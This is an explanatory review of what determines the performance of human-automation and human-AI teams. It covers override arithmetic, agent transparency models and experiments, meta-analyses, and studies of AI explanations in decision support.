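# What Determines the Performance of Human-Automation and Human-AI Teams Besides Transparency

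## Measuring a human and an automated system as a team

A human-automation team is a person and an automated system that share a task, such as a pilot and an autopilot, a control-room operator and the software that runs the plant, or a physician and a program that reads scans. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were examining such teams long before language models existed. Many of them have hoped to improve these teams through transparency, the display of a system's state, goals, reasoning, predictions or uncertainty to its operator. An explanation, which gives a reason for a particular output, is one form of transparency.

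The results are mixed. A good display does little for an operator who has no time to read it or knows too little about the task to use it. To judge what transparency contributes, one first has to measure how well the team performs, and there is more than one defensible way to do that.

### Who does what

In the simplest arrangement, an automated system advises a person, who makes the decision. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI recommended one of the two answers, but the participants made the final decision.

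A person can also supervise a system that acts. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes RoboLeader, a planning agent that mediates between one operator and a group of subordinate robots. The operator guides a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated environment, and RoboLeader notifies the operator when it recommends a route change. Most of the work happens without the operator, who intervenes when the plan looks wrong.

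Third, the person may only monitor the system. The same review covers a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad and chooses its own actions, such as taking cover or going around an obstacle. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats and monitored the robot through its display, which at that stage did not let them change the robot's priorities.

Writers on AI governance use a similar division. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person is in the loop if they approve each decision, on the loop if they monitor the system and intervene on exceptions, and over the loop if they set objectives and review aggregate performance. The match is only rough because, unlike a monitor, a person over the loop can change the objectives.

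The person's role in the team determines what researchers can measure. When the system gives advice, the person answers every case, and researchers can score each answer. When the person supervises the system, their contribution consists of interventions, including the ones they should have made but did not. A person who can only watch adds nothing to the result, so the team performs exactly as well as the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) holds that a mere observer cannot count as effective oversight for this reason, since the observer sees the harm coming but cannot avert it.

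### Two standards of success

Team performance is how well the person and the system do the task together, compared with either alone. Measuring it requires scores for the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from synergy, where it does better than both the person alone and the system alone.

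One of their examples concerns fake hotel reviews. People working alone spotted them with 55% accuracy, the AI alone reached 73%, and people with the AI's help reached 69%. The team meets the first standard because it was 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but it fails the second because anyone who cared only about accuracy would have done better using the AI alone.

Whether augmentation or synergy is the right standard depends on the alternatives. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible goal. Elsewhere, people who praise human-AI teams usually mean synergy, since without it one could simply use the better member alone. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation on average, but not synergy. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) call synergy "complementary team performance" in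 *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. They point out that studies showing an advantage over unaided people often do not analyze whether the team also beats the AI. A headline that AI "improves" a profession's accuracy may therefore be true without showing that the team does better than the AI alone.

The gap between the standards can be wide. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, difficult written cases and scored whether the correct diagnosis was among their top three. Clinicians without AI succeeded in 37.2% of cases, clinicians with suggestions from GPT-5 in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%. Clinicians with AI therefore scored about 20 points above clinicians without it and about 20 points below the AI alone.

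Whether a team outperforms its AI can depend on how reliable the AI is. Schlicker and colleagues lowered the reliability of their heart-sound AI from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the first block the team scored about 81%, below the AI. In the later blocks it scored above the AI but below what participants achieved unaided. The researchers name two possible criteria for successful oversight: the team does better than the AI, or it does at least as well as the unassisted human. In the later blocks the team met the first criterion but not the second. The first was easy to meet in the final block because the AI was always wrong, and the team still got only 58% right.

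### When overriding the AI helps

In a yes-or-no task, one can calculate exactly when a person makes the team more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person and is right with probability *a*. The person sees each answer and either accepts or overrides it. Let *f* be the share of the AI's correct answers that the person overrides, and *c* the share of its errors that the person overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding an error always produces the right one. The team is therefore right when the AI is right and the person accepts its answer, or when the AI is wrong and the person overrides it.

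Team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting the AI's accuracy on its own, *a*, from the team's accuracy leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*. The person improves on the AI's accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* exceeds *af*, that is, if they fix more errors than they introduce. Equivalently, *c*/*f* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*).

| AI accuracy (*a*) | *c* must exceed | Needed *c* when *f* is 5% | *f* at which even a perfect catcher only breaks even |
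|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 times *f* | 15% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9 times *f* | 45% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 times *f* | 95% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 times *f* | impossible | 1.0% |

In a thousand cases, an AI with 90% accuracy gets 900 right, and a reviewer who wrongly overrides 5% of those spoils 45 answers. The team outperforms the AI alone only if the reviewer also corrects more than 45 of the 100 errors. At 99% accuracy, the same override rate spoils about 50 answers, more than the reviewer could recover by correcting all 10 errors.

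A reviewer whose own error rates stay the same can improve on a weaker AI's results and worsen a stronger one's. Someone who wrongly overrides 5% of correct answers and corrects 60% of errors raises a 90% accurate AI to 91.5%, but lowers a 99% accurate AI to about 94.7%. As AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers they might wrongly change. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a compatible result for rules that combine a person's and an AI's answers according to their confidence. If their errors are independent, the largest possible gain is proportional to the error rate of the better team member.

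Measured values show how demanding the condition is even for a mediocre AI. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. They sorted the decisions into four outcomes:

- correct adherence, accepting right advice
- detrimental overriding, rejecting right advice
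- detrimental adherence, accepting wrong advice
- corrective overriding, rejecting wrong advice

Detrimental overrides made up 20.8% of all decisions and corrective ones 9.7%. That puts *f* at about 28%, *c* at about 39% and the team's accuracy at about 64%, some 11 points below the AI's. The participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they rejected wrong advice about 1.4 times as often as right advice, but they needed to reject it three times as often to match the AI's accuracy.

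Knowing how often people accept the advice is also not enough to determine the team's accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) models team accuracy as a range for each level of reliance. The range is widest when people accept advice exactly as often as the AI is right. If the AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person accepts two-thirds of its answers, team accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers the person accepts.

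Teams often do worse on real tasks than the formula implies, because when there are more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 image assessments. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they then accepted its recommendation and in 31.7% of those where they rejected it. Errors are also hard to catch. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and the physician submitted the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them, so *c* was at most 43%.

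There is some reason to expect *c* to fall as *a* rises. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and an AI's errors become rarer as it improves. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

Human review of a very accurate AI can still be worthwhile, because the formula counts every mistake as equally bad and often they are not. If letting an AI error through is *k* times as bad as spoiling a correct answer, review helps when *k*(1 − *a*)*c* exceeds *af*. At 99% accuracy and *f* of 5%, no catch rate is high enough if all mistakes count equally, but with a *k* of 10 the reviewer needs to catch just under 50% of the AI's errors. A more accurate AI may also handle more cases, so the total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. In an example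 from *Flow-by-Flow*, applications to a review agency triple while the agency's error rate halves, and harmful approvals rise by half. Still, the benefit of review can't be taken for granted. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents before companies deploy them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

### What the argument for transparency assumes

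In the formula, transparency can raise accuracy only by lowering *f* or raising *c*. The usual explanation is that it does so by changing people's trust in the system and their reliance on it. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the act of accepting the system's output or leaving a task to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes the two because either can occur without the other. For example, someone may have to use a system they distrust.

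*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), gives the classic account of how transparency improves performance. It defines agent transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. In this account, the right information leads operators to trust the system as much as its reliability warrants. They then make good decisions about when to use it, which improves performance. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency always to increase trust, because a display that reveals that a system is unreliable should reduce trust in it.

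Spelled out, the argument needs at least six premises:

1. The operator sees the information.
2. The operator has attention to spare for it.
3. The operator understands it.
4. The operator can tell good outputs from bad ones by it.
5. The operator adjusts reliance accordingly.
6. The operator has the time and the authority to act.

Each of these six conditions can fail while the others hold. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the rest, all six would hold in only about 53%. Few of them depend on the display alone. Whether they hold depends largely on the factors covered in the following sections: the relative skill of person and system, trust and habits of checking, workload, situation awareness, the division of control, and what the operator has learned.

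People may not notice even clear signs that an automated system is failing. In the final block of the heart-sound experiment, the audio and the picture came from different recordings, a deliberate sign that something was badly wrong. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. Transparency requires attention and also uses it up, since Chen and colleagues expect operators' workload to grow with the amount of information on the screen. Having too little to do can be just as bad. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

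An operator can also see and understand information that doesn't help in judging the output. Some of the used-car participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. People followed the AI more when the two assessments agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. With the plainest display, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With the richest, which added both the separate assessments and explanations, those figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. Team accuracy was higher with the richest display, at 66.9% compared with 61.8%, but this was because people agreed with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, so *f* and *c* both fell. If people accepted all the advice, the team would be exactly as accurate as the AI.

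Team performance also depends on whether people act on the information they receive. In the nephrology trial, clinicians first gave a wrong answer in 178 cases where GPT-5's suggestion was right. They corrected 85 of these answers after seeing the suggestion.

Sterz and colleagues argue that to be effective, a human overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Transparency mainly helps with knowledge. It cannot make up for a broken stop button or an organization that ignores the operator's objections by default. The EU's AI Act addresses some of these conditions for high-risk systems. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated version of July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly,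 disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article does not specify how much time they must have for each case.

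## Showing operators what an automated agent is doing

A legal duty to let overseers understand a system leaves open what to put on their screens. The best-known answer is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in their 2014 Army report. It sorts what an agent could display into three levels:

- Level 1: the agent's current state, goals and plan
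- Level 2: its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account
- Level 3: its predictions, their chances of coming true, and what it is uncertain about

The levels mirror the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, understands it, and foresees what comes next. Each step in Endsley's account depends on the one before, but the SAT levels are independent, so a designer could show an agent's predictions without its reasoning. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, notes that Chen and colleagues thought this might suit an operator who is short of time and needs only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

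### One plan at three levels

Suppose a man is missing near a military base, and an agent proposes sending Hawk, an uncrewed aircraft, and Panther, a ground vehicle. The details below follow the on-screen text from an experiment by Stowers and colleagues, as reproduced by Bhaskara.

At level 1, the operator sees the plan, which is for Hawk and Panther to search the area. Level 2 adds the reasons for the plan: Hawk is the fastest aircraft available, Panther can avoid pedestrians, and both search well in poor visibility. It also shows how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. At level 3, the operator also sees that Hawk should arrive first, that Panther should make good time on the base road, and that the length of the search is uncertain but the agent has assumed it will be short.

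Each level exposes a different kind of mistake. An operator who has just heard that Hawk is grounded can reject the plan at level 1. An operator who knows that the commander cares more about fuel than speed can see the problem in the weights at level 2. And one who knows that the missing man is hiding will see at level 3 that the plan rests on a bad assumption. In all three cases the operator knows something the agent does not, and an operator without such knowledge would have nothing to check the levels against. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives a similar example, in which an operator has intelligence reports that the agent lacks and can therefore tell it to ignore one of its constraints.

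That review also extends the model so that the agent receives information about the person's goals and reasoning too. Experiments so far have mostly tested the original, one-way version.

### Choosing between an agent's plans

The most favourable evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which a person accepts or rejects an agent's proposal. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), college students directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended one. The students had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against the commander's intent. They received four messages to help them, two of which were relevant. The researchers compared three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also included predictions and uncertainty, such as doubt about how fog would affect a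 vehicle's speed.

When the display showed the agent's reasoning, students accepted 87% of the correct recommendations, which Bhaskara reports as 11 percentage points more than with the basic plan. Adding uncertainty information raised this to 89%, a difference too small to count as a further gain. Overall performance, which includes rejecting the agent's bad recommendations, was best with the fullest display. Students took no longer to decide and reported no extra workload.

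In their replication, reported in 2016 and again in 2020, Stowers and colleagues included the agent's reasoning even in the plainest display. The next display added predictions, and the fullest added uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload did not rise, but this time people took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Bhaskara adds that participants rated the system as less usable when it displayed uncertainty, and that the 2016 account gave no statistics for how often they accepted correct recommendations.

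The two experiments provide only limited support for each other. Mercado and colleagues found that most of the gain in correct acceptances came from showing the agent's reasoning, but Stowers and colleagues could not test that step because all their displays included it. Mercado and colleagues could not separate the effects of predictions and uncertainty because they added both together in their fullest display.

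In a third experiment with uncrewed vehicles, a more transparent display did not make decisions more accurate. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, asked participants to pick the best vehicle for each mission with advice from a fallible decision aid. Participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator, and the researchers varied how much money was at stake in each decision. When the stakes were high, participants checked more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. With the more transparent display, they checked less and no longer slowed down for high-stakes decisions.

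Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, and it was one in their task, since people reached the same accuracy with less time and expense. Whether it would be a benefit elsewhere is less clear. People may check less because the display already contains what they would have looked up, or because a detailed display makes the advice look well founded, and equal accuracy is consistent with either explanation.

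*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) separates the error of rejecting correct advice from that of accepting wrong advice. In this experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with a sparse display and half with a rich one, and the decision aid was right 75% of the time. The rich display showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores, which made its mistakes visible. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. With the rich display, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and found the work easier, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

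In the formula for team accuracy, *f* (the share of correct answers that people override) fell while *c* (the share of errors that they override) stayed the same, which always makes the team more accurate. But if the danger lies in the system's errors, as it usually does in safety-critical work, the team is no safer, because people let the same share of errors through.

The same article cites similar results from two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. It also cites a worse result from Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in which people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) found that a transparent display helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid, but not from a highly reliable one. They suggest that people who expect good advice may not study the display closely enough.

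Simple statements of uncertainty did not solve the problem either. Half of the 131 students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, and had learned that these labels meant 90% or 60% sure. On average, the labels did not affect accuracy. When the aid was somewhat confident, students rejected more of its advice, whether it was correct or not. A person can use such a label to judge how often to doubt the aid, but not to locate its mistake.

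### How much reasoning to show

The RoboLeader experiments put operators under more pressure. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided the convoy while watching camera feeds for threats and answering their commander's questions. RoboLeader recommended a detour 18 times over three missions, and six of those recommendations were wrong. The commander's messages contained everything participants needed to spot the wrong ones.

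Each experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. The third saw both, along with how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the information. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the planned route only. In the second, it showed hazards on both routes, and the explanations were longer, listing each hazard and how RoboLeader had weighed it.

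| Average per participant | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
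| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, people who saw only RoboLeader's recommendation caught 46% of its errors, and people who also saw a short reason caught 81%. Those who saw the reason made the correct decision 87% of the time, compared with 78% for those who did not and 67% for RoboLeader alone. The difference between 87% and 78% fell just short of statistical significance. Designers hope for this result, because *c* rose a great deal and *f* hardly changed.

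Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit, and the share of errors caught fell back to 56%. Wright and colleagues think that participants did not know how to interpret a report that was, say, four hours old, and so deferred to RoboLeader. They also suggest that too much information can overwhelm people, but that explanation fits their data less well, because the addition was only a few words long and the group that saw it did not report a higher workload than the others.

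People may also have accepted so many bad detours because the researchers had told them that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. If that was true, an unnecessary detour did no harm, and some of what the researchers scored as complacency may have been reasonable caution.

The group that used RoboLeader most effectively also trusted it the least. Its trust scores were significantly lower than those of the group that also saw the age of the information, which accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as the first group. Choosing among the three displays by trust scores would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

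In the second experiment, RoboLeader's reasons made no significant difference. The map showed hazards on both routes, and even people who saw no reasons accepted only one wrong recommendation in six. The value of an explanation evidently depends on what the operator can already see. But these people made fewer correct decisions than in the first experiment. The scores imply that they wrongly rejected three or four of the 12 good recommendations, compared with about one before. The fuller map seems to have made people more willing to overrule RoboLeader, whether or not it was right. Individual differences also mattered more in this experiment, since people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency made worse decisions.

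### Watching without intervening

When a person only monitors an agent, researchers usually measure situation awareness by asking them what the agent is doing and will do next. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested displays for a robotic mule on 45 students. One group saw the robot's status, another also saw the terrain features behind its choices, and a third saw all of this plus its predictions and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload.

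Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) got a better result with a later display, which used icons they had tested on users. Each participant used four versions of the display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that people understood the robot's reasons and foresaw its next state better when the display included its predictions. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. The effects were modest, accounting for around 6% of the variation in scores. Comparing each person's scores across versions makes small effects easier to detect, which may explain why this experiment found effects that the earlier one missed.

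Neither experiment shows that transparency improves team performance, since the participants could not redirect the robot.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of these participants were students. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) instead studied licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Transparency helped in only two of its three experiments.

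In those two experiments, the automation controlled individual components. A plant has many interlocks, controllers, protections and automatic programs, each managing a small part of it, often without the crew seeing what they do. The transparent interface showed this activity next to the components on the crew's normal displays. It also had separate screens for detailed monitoring and spoken messages about what the automation was doing. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that with this interface, crews responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations in the process, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages explained both what equipment had failed and why.

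In the third experiment, an agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold, and the crew monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Some crews had extra screens that showed the agent's current step, upcoming actions, history and any alerts. Without those screens, crews had to infer what was happening from the plant's own readings. The extra screens made no difference to situation awareness, workload or goal achievement, but crews who had them noticed fewer process deviations and verified less of the system's information.

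Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency works for component-level automation, but that designers should be careful about assuming it works for agents. That is a fair summary of their results, but the agent may not have caused the difference, because at least three other things also changed.

One factor is where the information appeared. Operators who look at a valve also see any agent activity shown beside it, but they have to look away from the plant to read a separate screen about the agent. Van de Merwe and colleagues also list whether transparency information is integrated into the main displays among the factors that vary with the results.

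The crew's job also changed. In the component experiments they ran the plant, so they could use new information immediately, but in the last experiment they mostly watched and had fewer occasions to use it.

The comparison may also have favoured the crews without extra screens. They had to read the plant's instruments to find out what the agent was doing, and this is also how operators notice that something is going wrong. A summary of the agent's activity removes that reason to look at the instruments. If this is right, the problem is that the display replaced reading the instruments, and a display that sent operators back to them might do better. One could test this by showing the agent's current step beside the equipment it is operating. The three experiments cannot show whether this explanation is correct, because placement, job and type of automation all changed together.

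### Why the reviews disagree

Three reviews have summarized the evidence. Van de Merwe and colleagues began with 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) reviewed a broader set of studies. The third review is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, from Rajabiyazdi's doctoral research. Her slides, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), present it and compare it with the other two.

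| Review | Experiments | Outcomes | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Situation awareness, workload, performance | Narrative, grouped by the operator's task | A favourable trend that varies with task and display |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Performance, workload, trust, situation awareness | Partly statistical | Transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate |
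| Rajabiyazdi | 10 of 46 eligible | Task performance | Average effect across studies | No basis for concluding that transparency improves performance on average |

The reviews cover different experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed work from safety-critical fields, published up to the start of 2021. Rajabiyazdi required randomized experiments and needed results in a form she could pool, which many papers did not supply. Of her 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance, but only ten went into the average.

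The reviews also differ in which outcomes they count as success. In a narrative review, a display that improves situation awareness but not performance still adds to the favourable trend, whereas Rajabiyazdi's average excludes situation awareness, trust and workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues found transparency most promising where people judge an agent's proposals or supervise it and can step in. In six of their 17 experiments, people only watched.

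The reviews also differ in what they mean by transparency, which can include anything from a battery icon to a spoken explanation of why a pump failed. Rajabiyazdi, who titled one of her slides "Transparency is a mess," dealt with this by comparing displays that differed in a single type of information. In all 17 experiments in the other review, each more transparent display kept the previous one's information and added to it. Such designs can't show whether presenting an agent's predictions without its reasoning would help, though the SAT model allows for such displays.

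Later work makes it more plausible that the effect depends on the task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which describes a 2025 experiment on letting people choose how much transparency they see, predicted from the same researchers' earlier experiments that a more transparent display would improve accuracy by 0.43 standard deviations. If individual differences follow a bell curve, about two people in three would do better with the more transparent display. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports an experiment in which 34 ship navigators supervised a collision-avoidance system. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. Professionals are still the exception in this research, although 24 US Army aviators took part in a 2026 experiment that varied transparency together with the way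 automation takes over.

Rajabiyazdi, by contrast, found no evidence in her own experiment that showing people a machine-learning system's rationale improved their reliance, trust, workload or success at the task. In the experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic components with help from the system, which showed how much each measurement counted, the rules it had followed, or both.

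If the effect does vary this much, a favourable trend and an inconclusive average can both be correct. Suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but that the true effect differs from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that each experiment measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.35. These figures are only for illustration. The standard error of the average over ten experiments is then

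√((0.5² + 0.35²) / 10) ≈ 0.19

which gives a margin of error of about 0.38 either way. An average of 0.3 would be indistinguishable from zero, even though the benefit is real. With all 30 experiments that measured performance, the margin would shrink to about 0.22, and the same benefit would be detectable. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, accordingly says only that one cannot conclude that transparency helps on average, which is not the same as finding that it doesn't. Her average may also be too favourable, because she had not yet checked whether experiments with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

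More experiments would give a more precise estimate of transparency's average effect, but a designer needs to know its effect in a particular system. On the same illustrative figures, transparency would worsen performance in about 27% of tasks, even if researchers knew precisely how much it helps on average.

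## Explaining AI advice to the person who decides

Much AI advice concerns one case at a time, such as a scan, a loan application or an exam question. The person receives an answer, often with an explanation. Designers hope that flaws in the explanation will help people notice wrong answers. People would then override more of the AI's errors, which would raise *c* in the formula for team accuracy, without overriding more of its correct answers, which would raise *f*.

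### What each kind of explanation lets people check

| Kind | What the person sees | What they can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The words, measurements or image regions that counted most | Whether the AI looked at sensible evidence | Whether that evidence supports the answer |
| Similar examples | Past cases with known answers | Whether the cases look alike | Whether the likeness matters here |
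| Written reasons | An argument for the answer | Whether the facts and steps hold up | Whatever the argument leaves out |
| Confidence score | How sure the AI is | How often such answers are right, given a track record | Whether this answer is right |
| Cited sources | Links or quoted passages | Whether the source supports the answer | Whether the source is right |

A confidence score is strictly a display of uncertainty, not an explanation, because it gives no reason for the advice. It matters here because it is easy to produce and quick to read, so a more elaborate explanation should at least do better.

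### Explanations that made people agree

By that standard, explanations did poorly in an influential experiment. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies favourable to explanations had used an AI far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In one of those studies, people judging the nutritional content of food scored 46% alone, the AI scored 75%, and the two together scored 74%.

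Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw highlighted phrases that supported the answer or, for the logic questions, a short argument written by an expert. Others also saw the case for the AI's second choice. All participants learned after each item whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus if they were more accurate than the AI.

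On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, which was also higher than the AI's own score. When highlights were added, they scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, and phrases picked by a person worked no better than phrases picked by software. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

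Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of those mistakes were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants became wary after seeing a few obvious ones.

Showing people the AI's whole method has not worked reliably either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the selling prices of New York apartments with a statistical model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, including the dollar value it put on each feature, and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The predictions for the test apartments were nearly identical across versions, so the experiment isolated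 the effect of presentation. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and all four together had 3,800.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. Bansal and colleagues quote average errors from this work of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model, and $200,000 for the model alone.

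The model's estimate was much too high for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the model's formula corrected the estimate less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause of the mistake. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices, found the same result.

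An explanation can make people less likely to find an error even when it contains the clue to that error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that this happened because the formula drew participants' attention away from the apartment. In their last experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and among them, the difference nearly disappeared.

### When checking is worth the effort

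Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept wrong advice may be making a reasonable choice. An explanation gives people no new reason to check the advice if checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. Bansal's review tasks fit this description because participants needed only about 17 seconds per review and had to read most of it to know whether the highlights were misleading.

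Suppose a right answer is worth *V* to the person, the AI is wrong with probability *e*, and solving the task unaided takes effort worth *s*. Without an explanation, the person can accept the AI's answer, which is worth (1 − *e*)*V* on average, or solve the task, which is worth *V* − *s*. Solving the task is better only if *s* is less than *eV*.

An explanation adds another option, which is to check the answer at a cost of *k* and solve the task only if the answer turns out to be wrong. This is worth *V* − *k* − *es*. It beats accepting the answer unchecked if

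*k* < *e*(*V* − *s*)

Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. If solving an easy task takes 3 cents' worth of effort, people will solve it themselves and catch the AI's errors without any explanation. If solving a hard task takes 20 cents' worth, they will accept the AI's answer unless they can check it for less than 6 cents. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, checking has to cost less than 0.6 cents. The effort figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people never make mistakes when checking or solving. Still, the example shows why an explanation might help only on hard tasks, and why people might stop reading explanations as the AI improves.

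Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, in five experiments with 731 participants. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Participants first practised with feedback on whether their answers were right, then did the main part without it.

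The table gives the estimated drop in how often people accepted wrong answers, in the units of the researchers' statistical model, not percentage points. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| Comparison | Maze | Estimated drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn route instead of no route | Small (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Drawn route instead of no route | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
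| Drawn route instead of no route | Large (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn route instead of written route | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
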